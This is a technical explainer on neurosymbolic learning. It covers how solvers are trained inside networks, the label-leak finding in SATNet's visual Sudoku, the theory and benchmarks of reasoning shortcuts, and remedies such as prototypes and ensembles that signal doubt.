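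Other solvers choose among separate options, such as routes on a map. Vlastelica and colleagues proposed a method in 2019 that treats such a solver as a black box and runs it again during training. Suppose g looks at a map and estimates the costs of two routes as 3 and 4. The solver picks the first route, but the second is correct. The method raises the cost of the wrong route and lowers the cost of the right one by some amount t, and then runs the solver on the new costs. With t = 2 the costs are 5 and 2, and the solver picks the second route. The gradient for the original costs is

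(new choice − old choice) / t = ((0, 1) − (1, 0)) / 2 = (−½, ½).

Training moves against the gradient, so g learns to give the first route a higher cost and the second a lower one. With t = 0.2, the costs would be 3.2 and 3.8, so the solver's choice would not change and the gradient would still be zero. In effect, the method replaces a stepped error function with straight lines between points on the steps, and t sets the length of the lines.

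Fredrikson and colleagues point out that this works only if the solver's objective is linear in its inputs, as the total length of a route is. Digit addition has no such costs to adjust, so it needs a different method.

### Adding up every reading that fits

DeepProbLog keeps all of g's uncertainty. To train on two handwritten digits with a known sum, it adds up the probabilities of every pair of digits that gives that sum:

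p(sum = 8) = Σ p₁(a) · p₂(b), over all a and b with a + b = 8.

The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* gives a general form of this loss, in which the sum can cover all or only some of the symbol choices that fit the answer.

Take pictures of a 3 and a 5. Suppose g gives the first picture a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being a 2, and the second a probability of 0.6 of being a 6 and only 0.4 of being a 5. Two pairs fit the answer:

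p(sum = 8) = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.44.

The pair (3, 5) supplies 73% of that total and (2, 6) the other 27%. Training pulls each picture's probabilities toward these shares. The probability of a 5 in the second picture rises from 0.40 toward 0.73, which is a big improvement, but the probability of a 3 in the first picture falls from 0.80 toward 0.73, which is slightly harmful. Both pairs add up to the correct sum, so the wrong pair gets some of the credit. Other training examples, in which the same digits appear with different partners, have to correct this.

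The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of digits. Two digits can add up to 8 in nine ways, but five digits can add up to 22 in 6,000 ways. Scallop, a later system, therefore keeps only the k most likely combinations. In this example, with k = 1, it would keep only (3, 5) and give it all the credit, which is better than using the full sum. But if g had initially given (2, 6) a higher probability, that pair would have received all the credit.

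According to Fredrikson and colleagues, both systems can also express only some rules. Neither handles negation in general, and the team could not write its logic puzzle or Sudoku rules in Scallop.

### Finding the bits that conflict

SMTLayer rounds g's output to definite symbols and then uses the solver to trace a wrong answer back to some of them. Its solver handles satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which means deciding whether a set of formulas can all be true when they combine logic with other subjects, such as arithmetic. The digits reach the solver as bits, four for each digit. Suppose g misreads the 5 in 3 + 5 = 8 as a 6. One training step then goes as follows:

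1. g outputs 0011 for the first picture (3) and 0110 for the second (6).
2. The solver adds them and returns 01001, which is 9.
3. The gradient of the error shows that the last bit of the answer is wrong. Since a bit has only two values, the layer can work out the correct answer, 01000, which is 8.
4. The solver looks for a smallest set of input bits that cannot all be right if the sum is 8. The last bits of the two digits are enough, because 0011 is odd, 0110 is even, and an odd and an even number cannot add up to 8.
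5. The layer sends gradients to those two bits, pushing each toward its opposite value. The other six bits get a gradient of zero, because their absence from the conflict doesn't show whether they are right.

This step is only partly helpful. The last bit of the 6 should change, since 5 is 0101, but the layer also pushes the last bit of the 3, which was already right. The 6 has a second wrong bit, which gets no correction yet. If both chosen bits flipped, the readings would be 2 and 7, which still add up to 9. So SMTLayer, like DeepProbLog, needs many examples for the correct pushes to outweigh the wrong ones.

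A second version of the backward step also uses g's confidence. It keeps the set of bits with the highest total confidence that is consistent with a sum of 8, and changes the rest. If g is sure of the 3 but unsure about the last two bits of the 6, the step changes those two bits, which turns the 6 into a 5. Fredrikson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this version gives g the same gradients as true digit labels would. One condition is that exactly one set of symbols produces each answer. Addition doesn't meet this condition for any sum except 0 and 18, so the proof doesn't cover the team's main experiment. They found no advantage for the second version, and all their reported results come from models trained with the first.

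### Training on equal digits only

The main experiment trains networks to add pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, using training data with a built-in spurious correlation. In the hardest version, every training example shows the same digit twice (two different pictures of a 3, say), while the test uses all pairs. Fredrikson and colleagues also tried training sets with more of the possible pairs, always with 60,000 examples. The ordinary network has the same digit-reading layers as the others but uses a small learned network instead of the solver. The other models had some preliminary training with such a network in place of the solver. These are accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs.

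| Share of pairs in training | Ordinary network | SATNet | Scallop | SMTLayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (equal digits only) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 33.7 | 98.1 |
| 25% | 32.5 | 34.2 | 65.8 | 98.3 |
| 50% | 51.5 | 54.8 | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| 75% | 76.1 | 78.4 | 93.5 | 98.5 |
| 100% | 98.3 | 96.7 | 98.6 | 98.5 |

The ordinary network's 10.0% accuracy equals the share of test pairs that appeared in training, since 10 of the 100 possible pairs have equal digits. Its accuracy tracks that share throughout the column, which suggests it learns answers for particular pairs and very little about addition. Training on equal digits also includes no odd sums, so the network isn't trained to produce one, although half of all pairs have an odd sum.

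*Grounding Neural Inference with Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a 2023 conference paper by Wang, Vijayakumar and colleagues, reports the same figures for SMTLayer, SATNet and Scallop as their earlier preprint. It leaves out the ordinary network, whose scores appear only in the preprint.

SATNet also contains a solver, but it has to learn the rules, and it scores almost the same as the ordinary network. The two digits in each training example are equal, so "double the first digit" fits the training data as well as addition does. A solver therefore did not help much here unless it had the right rules.

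Scallop had the right rules and, like SMTLayer, received the digits separately, but that was still not enough. When Wang and colleagues checked what each model's g had learned from equal digits, SMTLayer's g produced the right digit about 99% of the time, and Scallop's only about half the time.

One possible reason is a trap in the loss that adds up all fitting pairs. Suppose g gives every picture of a 4 a probability of ½ of being a 3 and ½ of being a 5. Two such pictures then have a probability of ½ of adding up to 8. If g moves a small probability ε to the correct digit, taking it equally from the other two, the probability of the right sum becomes

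ε² + (1 − ε)²/2.

For ε = 0.1 this is 0.415, which is worse than before, so training pushes g back to where it was. Moving more weight to the 4 helps only after ε passes ⅓. A training example such as 4 + 1 = 5 would keep g from getting stuck, because reading the 4 as a 3 or a 5 gives the wrong sum. That would fit the recovery to 98.4% when training includes half of the pairs. SMTLayer rounds each picture to a single digit, so a picture cannot count as two digits at once. This explanation is a guess, since neither paper includes an analysis of which wrong digits Scallop's g output.

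SMTLayer's robustness comes with longer training times. One pass through the addition data took about 75 seconds, compared with 7 for the ordinary network and 96 for Scallop. On Sudoku, SMTLayer took more than forty times as long as the ordinary network.

### Separate digits or one picture

In the experiment with pictures of equations, every training example has a = b and an odd x. The results show when the solver fails to stop the model learning the wrong correlation. The scores below are accuracies in per cent.

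| What g receives | Final part learned from data | Final part is a solver with the correct formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Each digit as a separate picture | 24.1 | 98.2 |
| The whole equation as one picture | 25.4 | 25.4 |

Of the four combinations, only separate pictures with correct formulas works. A final part that has to learn from biased data can learn the link between the digits even when the pictures are separate, because it receives both digits. When g sees both digits, it can learn the link itself, even if the formulas are correct.

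To see why separate pictures block the link, return to addition and let f(i) be the digit that g reports for picture i. In training, any two pictures of a 3 have the sum 6. For three such pictures i, j and k,

f(i) + f(j) = 6 and f(i) + f(k) = 6,

so f(j) = f(k). The same argument applies to every pair, so g must report the same digit for all of them, and that digit must be 3. Although the training set contains only equal pairs, the rule of addition leaves just one way to read each digit. At test time, g reads a 3 in the same way whether the other digit is a 3 or a 5, because it never sees the other digit.

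If g received both digits in one picture, training would require only that its two output digits add up to 6. It could recognise the left digit and output it twice. This works for every training example, but on 3 + 5 it would output 3 and 3, and the solver would correctly add them to get 6. The same failure can occur in algebra. The solution of 2x + 4 = 10 is 3, but if g outputs b as a copy of a, the solver receives 2x + 2 = 10 and returns 4.

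The argument for separate pictures also depends on using the same g for both positions. If each position had its own network, the left one could read every 3 as a 4 and the right one every 3 as a 2, and the sum would still be 6 for every pair of 3s in training. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) includes digit-addition experiments with one shared network and with a separate network for each position.

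Equal digits are also an unusually easy correlation for the solver to overcome, because each sum identifies the digits. A sum of 6 always means two 3s, so the answers are almost as informative as digit labels. If training instead always paired a 3 with a 5, and neither digit appeared anywhere else, the network could read both as a 4 and still satisfy the rule every time. This would be a reasoning shortcut, and putting the digits in separate pictures would not prevent it. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) notes that addition has no such shortcuts when training includes every pair of digits.

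Using separate pictures doesn't stop g from learning a spurious correlation within a single picture either. If every 3 in the training set were on red paper, g could learn to recognise the paper, and the solver would still receive the right digit throughout training.

The whole-equation result is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Fredrikson and colleagues attribute the failure to the network learning the training bias when it is given the full picture. That is plausible, but this g also had a harder task. It had to pick out the digits while ignoring a letter and some arithmetic symbols, and it had a much larger layer to train. The team does not report how the same network does when a, b and x vary freely in training. A score of 98% in that case would make the bias the whole explanation, whereas 40% would mean that much of the failure came from misreading the picture.

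The preprint also assumes that another program has already found the digits and cut them out, which is itself a strong structural prior. This assumption is reasonable for handwritten equations but harder to justify for a street scene. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) tries to learn how to divide a picture into objects while also learning to recognize the digits, using only their total as the label. In one of its tests, the scenes contain more objects than in training, and some totals are new. This is a useful test of whether the model treats objects separately, but a harder test would break a correlation between objects that held in training.

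### When the solver has to learn the rules

SATNet is based on the MAXSAT problem, which is to give each variable the value true or false so that as many clauses as possible hold. With v_i = 1 for true and −1 for false, clause j holds if

s_ij · v_i > 0 for at least one variable i.

The number s_ij is 1 if clause j contains variable i, −1 if it contains "not i", and 0 if it contains neither. Sudoku has 729 variables, one for each combination of a cell and a digit. The clause "the first cell is not a 5, or the second cell is not a 5" has −1 for two of these variables and 0 for the rest. SATNet solves a smooth approximation of this problem and learns the clauses from data by adjusting the numbers s_ij during training.

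A solver inside the network works well when the input is already symbolic. After training on 9,000 Sudoku puzzles without being told the rules, SATNet solved 98.3% of new ones. Its best-known result was on visual Sudoku, where the given digits are MNIST pictures. It solved 63.2% of those puzzles. Its designers put the theoretical best at 74.8%, because a puzzle has 36.2 given digits on average, and a classifier that reads each one correctly 99.2% of the time has a 0.992^36.2 chance of reading them all correctly.

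In 2020, Chang and colleagues found that the visual result depended on leaked labels. The training loss compared SATNet's output with the completed puzzle in all 81 cells, including those whose digits the puzzle gave. This is harmless in symbolic Sudoku, because SATNet copies the given digits to its output and they add nothing to the loss. In visual Sudoku, the completed puzzle's digits for those cells show which digit is in each picture, so training taught g to classify digits from labels. The task was supposed to provide only the solutions of the other cells.

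When Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the loss, accuracy stayed at 97.6% on symbolic Sudoku but fell to 0% on visual Sudoku, where the digit classifier g never did better than chance. Even when the given cells stayed in the loss and leaked their labels, the team's own runs on visual Sudoku averaged only 11.9%, because 8 of 10 failed completely. In the two that succeeded, SATNet began to learn the puzzle only after g had learned the digits from the leaked labels.

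Chang and colleagues also built a much easier test. The model is given a picture of one digit and has to switch on the matching output variable out of ten, where the match between digits and outputs is fixed but unknown. A small ordinary network scored 72.1% on average. SATNet scored 19.9% when both of its parts learned at the same rate, and 96.3% when g learned a hundred times more slowly. Changing other settings raised this to 99.1%. So SATNet can learn to read symbols in a simple case, but only with careful tuning, and none of the settings they tried solved visual Sudoku.

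### Repairing SATNet

Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, solved the version without leaked labels by giving g a better starting point. They first sorted the digit pictures into nine groups by appearance, using a method that needs no labels, and trained g to recognise the groups. After this step, g can separate 3s from 5s but has no information about which group is called "3". The labels for the empty cells can supply that information because they use the real numerals. The rules of Sudoku alone would not be enough, since swapping all the 3s and 5s in a valid grid gives another valid grid.

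A special loss finds the match between groups and numerals while SATNet learns the rules:

L = 1 − mean over i of max over j of exp(−D(y_j, ŷ_i)).

Here ŷ_i is the set of places where the model puts group i, y_j is the set of places where numeral j belongs, and D is zero when they agree. The loss reaches zero only when every group matches a numeral. Topan and colleagues replace the maximum with a smoother function, which trains better. At the end of this stage the model fills in only 22.3% of cells correctly, but this is usually enough to match the groups to the numerals. They then keep this matching fixed and finish training in the ordinary way.

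Topan and colleagues' method solved 64.8% of puzzles without leaked labels, compared with 0% for the original SATNet and 66.5% for SATNet with the leak. They also traced the failed runs in Chang and colleagues' experiment to the code. After they fixed a bug and changed how the program returned its readings of the given cells, training with the leak became stable.

The repair needs about 88% of the pictures to be in the right group at the start, and 4 of 10 sorting runs fell short of that. MNIST digits are also especially easy to sort by appearance. In photographs, the most obvious groups might be based on the background, and then this first stage would teach g a spurious feature before the solver had any influence.

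Topan and colleagues also tested how misread digits affect SATNet. They took symbolic Sudoku, where SATNet solved 96.6% of puzzles, and changed one given digit in each. Accuracy fell to 3.2% when the altered puzzle still had a solution and to 0% when it did not, so a single misread digit almost always makes SATNet fail. Misread digits also account for most of the errors in their visual Sudoku result. Their digit classifier, g, read 98.9% of the given digits correctly, so it would read all 36 in a puzzle correctly about 67% of the time, close to the 64.8% of puzzles that the system solved.

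A solver with the true rules can do better, because a misread digit often contradicts them. If g reads two 7s in the same row, at least one of them must be wrong. SMTLayer can use such contradictions at test time by dropping g's least confident readings. With the full training set, it solved 79.1% of visual puzzles, slightly more than SATNet's supposed limit of 74.8%. With a tenth of the training set, it solved 66.0%, while SATNet solved none.

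In that comparison, the 63.2% that Fredrikson and colleagues list for SATNet with the full training set is the original figure, which benefits from the leaked labels. Their own model started with Topan and colleagues' method of sorting the digits without labels, so even with the correct rules, they did not rely on the solver alone to train g to recognize the digits.

A model that has to learn the rules can sometimes do almost as well as one that has them built in. Fredrikson and colleagues also tested the models on puzzles with three speakers, one of whom is guilty and lies while the others tell the truth. In one example, Alice says that Bob did not do it, Bob says that Alice is innocent, and Charlie, who is guilty, says that Alice did it. The test puzzles used combinations of statements that never appeared in training, and the team expected only SMTLayer, which has the rules built in, to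 succeed. It solved 86.1% of them, but SATNet, which learns the rules, solved 84.6%. The ordinary network solved 54.2%. SATNet seems able to learn rules from a limited set of examples. It fails on the equal-digits task because the examples there all fit a simpler rule.

*Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025) presents a method that learns rules without running a solver during training, because exact solvers are slow on the garbled puzzles that g produces early on. It uses a solver only afterwards, to produce answers. The method can learn constraints and an objective together, and Sudoku is one of the paper's examples. Its layer has to be the last one in the network, whereas SATNet and similar layers can go anywhere. Training without a solver should reduce the computation needed for training, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity in a biased training set, where "double the first digit"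 and addition may fit the data equally well.

### More recent robustness tests

*On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) compares neurosymbolic models trained end to end with fully neural ones. The neurosymbolic models were more dependable on arithmetic tasks with large inputs, where the neural models struggled to learn robust reasoning, but this advantage was not universal. Some neurosymbolic models had learned shortcuts that left their ordinary accuracy unchanged but made them easier to fool with adversarial changes (small alterations designed to cause errors). As in the whole-equation result, correct rules in r did not guarantee a reliable g.

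*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compares two ways of supplying g. One trains it through Scallop on the task's dataset. The other prompts a large pretrained model, such as Gemini, to read the symbols, then passes them to the same kind of program. The advantage of the Scallop-trained models often came from ambiguous pictures, where their answers matched the dataset's labels and Gemini's did not. The paper interprets this as a sign that they had memorised noise and biases in the dataset. That is reasonable, but they could also have learned something real about how the people in the dataset write.

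The stronger evidence comes from adding noise to pictures of five digits that the models had to sum. The noise was too faint to make the digits harder for a person to read, but it lowered the Scallop-trained model's accuracy below the prompted model's. The noise doesn't change the rules of addition, so the extra errors must come from g.

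## Can a network obey the built-in rules and still learn the wrong concepts?

The faint noise made the Scallop-trained model add incorrectly, so a tester could see the errors. But the perception part g can also be wrong while every training answer is right, as in the driving network that reports every pedestrian as a red light. This can happen even with unbiased training data if the rules give the same answer for several combinations of concepts.

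### Six ways to read four sums

Marconato and three co-authors proposed a formal definition of a reasoning shortcut in 2023, and Marconato and colleagues restate it with small changes in their introduction to the subject. Let c be the true concepts in an input, such as the digits (0, 6), and let α(c) be the concepts that g reports for it. With r for the rules, α is a reasoning shortcut if

r(α(c)) = r(c) for every c in the training data, but α(c) ≠ c for at least one possible c.

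This version assumes that every input has one correct set of concepts and that those concepts determine the answer.

Suppose the training data contain only four sums of handwritten digits: 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. Addition is built into the model, and the same g classifies each picture separately. Let t be the digit that g outputs for pictures of a 6. To get the first and third sums right, g must output 6 − t for a 0 and 10 − t for a 4. The fourth sum then requires 12 − (10 − t), or 2 + t, for an 8, and the second requires 8 − t for a 2. Each output must be between 0 and 9, so t can be any digit from 1 to 6.

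| Picture | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 | t = 6 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

In all six columns, the model gets all four sums right, but in five of them it misreads every digit. The new sum 6 + 8 reveals the mistake. With t = 5, the model reads it as 5 + 7 and answers 12 instead of 14.

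The training sums always pair a 0, 2 or 4 with a 6 or 8, so g can raise its readings of one group and lower those of the other by the same amount without changing the totals. Only a sum of two digits from the same group reveals this shift. For 0 + 8, the model adds 6 − t and 2 + t and gets 8 whatever t is, and 2 + 6 also comes out right every time. Adding 6 + 6 = 12 to the training data would force t to be 6, which is why the equal digits in SMTLayer's experiment were such informative examples.

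### What determines the number of shortcuts

Under the same assumptions, the number of shortcuts is

(number of maps α that g can learn and that satisfy r(α(c)) = r(c) for every training c) − 1,

where the 1 is the correct map. Marconato and colleagues identify four things that affect this number: the rules, the training data, the loss, and the maps that g is able to learn.

The number of possible shortcuts depends on how many combinations of concepts lead to the same answer under the rules. If M combinations share an answer, g can map each of them to any of the M and still get the answer right, which gives M^M possible mappings. In a simplified driving task with three yes-or-no concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian), one of the eight combinations means "go" and the other seven mean "stop". A g that processes the whole scene at once has 7⁷ = 823,543 ways to get every action right,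 even if the training data include all eight combinations. A rule that computes 2a + b from two bits a and b allows no shortcuts, because each combination gives a different answer.

More varied training data reduce the number. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, counted the maps that fit two rules about three bits, for a g that treats each bit separately. When training covers all eight combinations, 6 maps fit the rule "all three bits are 1" and 24 fit XOR. With a single training example, 192 maps fit XOR, and 48 or 336 fit the other rule, depending on whether the example's answer is yes or no. (The team describes all of these as shortcuts, but the totals appear to include the correct map. The 6, for example, are the six orders in which g can report three bits.)

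One way to exclude some of the maps that the rules allow is to add a reconstruction loss, which requires a second network to redraw the pictures from the reported concepts. In the four sums, t = 3 turns both 0 and 6 into a 3, so the second network could not redraw both correctly. The reconstruction loss therefore excludes t = 2, 3, 4 and 5, which all give two different digits the same name. It doesn't exclude t = 1, which gives the five digits five different wrong names.

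Reading each object separately has the largest effect here. If g received both digits in one picture, it could output any pair with the right total. There are 7 such pairs for a sum of 6, 9 for each of the two sums of 10, and 7 for a sum of 12, which gives 7 × 9 × 9 × 7 = 3,969 ways to fit the training data, compared with six for separate pictures. For XOR of two bits, separate reading cuts the number of shortcuts from 15 to 1, leaving only the one that swaps 0s and 1s.

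Counting by hand soon becomes impractical. Bortolotti and colleagues wrote a program, countrss, that turns the conditions on α into a logical formula and uses an existing solver to count its solutions, exactly or approximately. The program doesn't need a trained model, so a designer can use it to compare versions of a task. But it needs a full description of the concepts and rules, which is realistic for digits but less so for street scenes.

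The count also assumes that r is fixed. If the model has to learn the rules as well, there can be many more wrong solutions, including ones where the concepts are right and the rule is wrong, as on CLEVR-Hans. Marconato and colleagues call these joint reasoning shortcuts and warn that learning accurate concepts from labels doesn't guarantee that the model finds the correct rule.

### What the theory guarantees

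More data of the same kind cannot resolve the ambiguity. Marconato and colleagues show that if g can represent any function and the rules give the same answer for different concepts, a model that has learned the wrong concepts can still fit unlimited training data perfectly. A million more pictures of the four sums would still leave six possible values of t.

A stronger result concerns how wrong the concepts can be. It uses two measures of error, the label risk and the concept risk:

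R_Y = average of −log p(correct answer), R_C = average of −log p(correct concepts).

It also uses "knowledge complexity", the average number of concept combinations that an answer rules out. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, a sum of 6 or 12 rules out 93 and a sum of 10 rules out 91, so the average over the four training sums is 92. The maximum is 99, when each answer leaves only one pair. By the theorem, if the average is below the maximum and g is unrestricted, some g has zero label risk and an arbitrarily large concept risk, so the label risk alone cannot bound the concept risk.

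This impossibility result is less alarming than it sounds, because it proves only that such a g exists, not that training will find it. An infinite concept risk also doesn't mean that g makes many mistakes. The risk is infinite if g gives the correct concepts a probability of zero on just one rare kind of input, even if it identifies the concepts correctly in every other input.

If the count of shortcuts is zero, any model that fits the answers perfectly must have the right concepts. This result requires the assumptions behind the count and one more, which Marconato and colleagues call extremality. Under extremality, a model that divides its probability between two sets of concepts with different answers must also be less confident in its answer. DeepProbLog meets this condition. If it gives 0 + 1 and 0 + 2 a probability of ½ each, neither answer can have a probability above ½. Some models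 based on fuzzy logic, which uses degrees of truth between 0 and 1, may not meet it. The result also doesn't cover training runs that get stuck before they fit the answers.

Another result covers models that apply one g to each of k separate objects. It requires that k copies of one concept always give a different answer from k copies of another. Addition meets this condition because 5 + 5 and 6 + 6 differ, but XOR doesn't because two 0s and two 1s both give 0. When the condition holds, the concept error rate is at most proportional to the k-th root of the answer error rate as the answer error rate approaches zero.

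For addition, suppose the two digits in each example are drawn independently, and let q be the probability that a picture shows a 6 and g classifies it as a 5. Then with probability q², both pictures show a 6 and g classifies both as a 5, so the model answers 10 instead of 12. The answer error rate is therefore at least q². If 1% of answers are wrong, q can be at most 10%.

Marconato and colleagues state this result without requiring the draws to be independent, but it needs that condition or a similar one. The four sums use addition and separate pictures, yet with t = 5 every answer is right even though every digit is wrong. The argument fails here because no training example contains two 6s.

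### Right answers beside wrong concepts

Whether real models take these shortcuts is an empirical question, and the benchmark by Bortolotti and colleagues, rsbench, exists to answer it. It has eight tasks in arithmetic, logic and driving, and most come with a program for generating new data. The team tested five kinds of model on three of them:

- MNAdd-EvenOdd asks for the sum of two handwritten digits, which are either both even or both odd in any example, and includes only some of the possible pairs.
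- Kand-Logic shows pictures of coloured shapes and asks whether they fit a common pattern.
- SDD-OIA shows computer-drawn street scenes and asks which actions are safe.

Two of the models, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks (LTN), are neurosymbolic. LTN applies the rules with fuzzy logic. The others are a concept bottleneck that learns its own final layer, an ordinary network, and a classifier built on CLIP, a pretrained model that links images with text. The scores below are F1 averaged over classes. F1 combines how often a model is right when it predicts a class with what share of that class's members it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

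| Model | EvenOdd, answers | EvenOdd, concepts | Kand-Logic, answers | Kand-Logic, concepts | Driving, answers | Driving, concepts | Driving with a new rule, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| LTN | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
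| CLIP classifier | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

DeepProbLog on EvenOdd is the clearest case, since its answers were nearly perfect but it got almost no digits right. Its concept score of 0.06 is lower than guessing among ten digits would give, which is what a systematic misreading would produce. In the four sums, too, any wrong t makes every digit wrong. DeepProbLog also used only about four of the ten digit names on average, much as t = 3 reduces five digits to three.

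Bortolotti and colleagues' conclusion that all the tasks induced shortcuts in all the models is too broad. A model that learns a reasoning shortcut gets the training answers right, but LTN and the ordinary network often gave wrong answers on EvenOdd, so they may have failed to learn the task. The concept scores of the ordinary network and the CLIP classifier are also uncertain, because neither model reports concepts and the team inferred them from the models' internal activity with a method that adds noise. The concept bottleneck had help from concept labels on 20 to about 700 examples per task.

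In the last column, the scenes include emergencies in which the vehicle may cross a red light, so a network that confuses red lights with pedestrians could drive at people. All five models did worse. DeepProbLog lost 18 points, LTN lost 10, the ordinary network lost 46 and the CLIP classifier lost only 9. CLIP also scored highest, although the neurosymbolic models should have had an advantage, because the team could replace their old rules with the new ones, whereas the ordinary network and CLIP have no separate rules to replace. The comparison reports only answer scores for this setting, so it cannot show how much of each loss came from wrong concepts. A concept score for the same scenes would have been more informative.

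### Remedies that add structure and remedies that add labels

The table applies the main remedies to the four sums, where separate reading has already reduced the possibilities to six.

| Remedy | Values of t that remain | Structure or supervision? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for pictures of a 4 | 1 | Supervision | Someone has to label concepts |
| The product as a second answer | 1 | Supervision, with an extra rule | A second answer for every example |
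| Reconstruction | 2 | Neither; it changes the loss | A second network that redraws the input |
| An ensemble that signals doubt | 6, with visible disagreement | Neither; it changes the training and output | Several perception networks |
| Prototypes | 1, if pictures of the same digit group together | Both | A few labelled pictures |
| A pretrained model as g | Does not depend on the sums | Supervision from other data | A large model, with errors of its own |

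In theory, labeling the digit 4 rules out the wrong concepts, because reading it correctly means 10 − t = 4, so t = 6 and all the other digits follow. Training the network to give the product of the two digits as well can do the same. The product of 0 and 6 is 0, and (6 − t) · t is 0 only for t = 6 among the allowed values. A second task that only required the network to say whether the first digit is even would not be enough, because t could still be 2, 4 or 6.

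Marconato and colleagues also recommend combining sums with products, but their example doesn't work. Its training data are 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, and they claim that the sum and product together leave only the correct reading. A g that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20. Adding the product rules out the wrong readings in the four sums only because their digits recur in different pairs.

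In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared several remedies on EvenOdd. Their "entropy" remedy rewards g for using all the concepts about equally often. The semantic loss model penalises outputs that conflict with the rules instead of computing the answer from them. The scores are concept F1.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
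| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Labels and entropy | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Labels, entropy and reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

In the row for labels alone, DeepProbLog scored a surprisingly low 0.01, less than it would have scored by reading only the labelled 4s and 9s correctly. So it had not learned even the digits it had labels for, and ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation. The counting theory describes the solutions that fit the training data best, but training also has to reach one of them. The entropy term has no proven effect on the number of shortcuts, but adding it raised the score to 0.96, probably because it kept g from settling on a few digit names early on. The balance between the losses could also matter.

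Prototypes change how g chooses a concept. For each concept, the network turns one or more labelled pictures into vectors and averages them into a prototype, m_c. It turns a new picture x into a vector z and compares distances:

p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ_k exp(−‖z − m_k‖²).

If the squared distance is 1 to the prototype for 4 and 3 to the prototype for 9, and the other prototypes are far away, the picture is a 4 with a probability of about 0.88. Training on the rules then moves z, but how strongly each prototype affects this movement depends on how probable its concept already is. In one of Andolfi and Giunchiglia's examples, a picture of a dog lies close to the "dog" prototype and far from "shark". The training signal from the rules is about 2.0 through "dog" and 0.0005 through "shark", whereas in an ordinary network it is about 1.0 for each of the four animals. The labelled pictures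 therefore still influence how g learns from unlabelled ones.

With prototypes and one labelled picture per digit, ten in all, DeepProbLog's concept score on EvenOdd rose from 0.04 to 0.96. On Kand-Logic, prototypes and nine labelled pictures raised it from 0.25 to 0.94. To separate the effect of the prototypes from that of the labels, Andolfi and Giunchiglia trained ordinary networks, without the prototypes, on the same labelled pictures and more than 150 altered copies before training them on the rules. DeepProbLog then scored 0.55 on EvenOdd and 0.91 on Kand-Logic. So the prototypes made a large difference on EvenOdd's handwritten digits, but nearly all of the improvement on Kand-Logic came from the labels.

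DeepProbLog's score with prototypes on Kand-Logic fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example, and to 0.42 when two had none.

The theoretical case for prototypes also depends on the strong assumption that all pictures of a concept lie closest to the same prototype. If so, g has already sorted the pictures correctly, and the labels only have to name the groups. This assumption is easy to meet with digits and simple shapes but not with street scenes, because one picture can contain a pedestrian, a red light and a dozen other things. On BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam pictures, Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 pictures with 21 yes-or-no concepts each, for a total of 2,646 labels. DeepProbLog's concept score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.15, so the gain could be due to chance. Marconato and colleagues list four remedies that researchers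 have tried on this dataset, including concept labels and prototypes, and none removed the shortcuts.

### Signalling doubt

BEARS, a method from 2024, assumes that some shortcuts will remain and aims to show which concepts they affect. It trains an ensemble of perception networks, usually 5 to 10, with a loss that rewards them for finding different readings that all fit the answers, then averages their outputs. The networks have to agree on concepts that the training data determine, but they can disagree where the data leave a choice, which makes the average uncertain. In the driving task, the ensemble should be confident about green lights but uncertain whether a given object is a pedestrian or a red light.

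In the four sums, an ensemble of six networks, one for each value of t, would give a picture of a 6 a probability of ⅙ for each digit from 1 to 6. Each network would still answer 0 + 6 correctly, because its readings of the two pictures add up to 6. A single network that outputs separate probabilities for each picture could not represent this uncertainty without losing accuracy. If it spread its probability evenly over 0 to 5 for the 0 and over 1 to 6 for the 6, the probability of the right sum would drop from 1 to ⅙.

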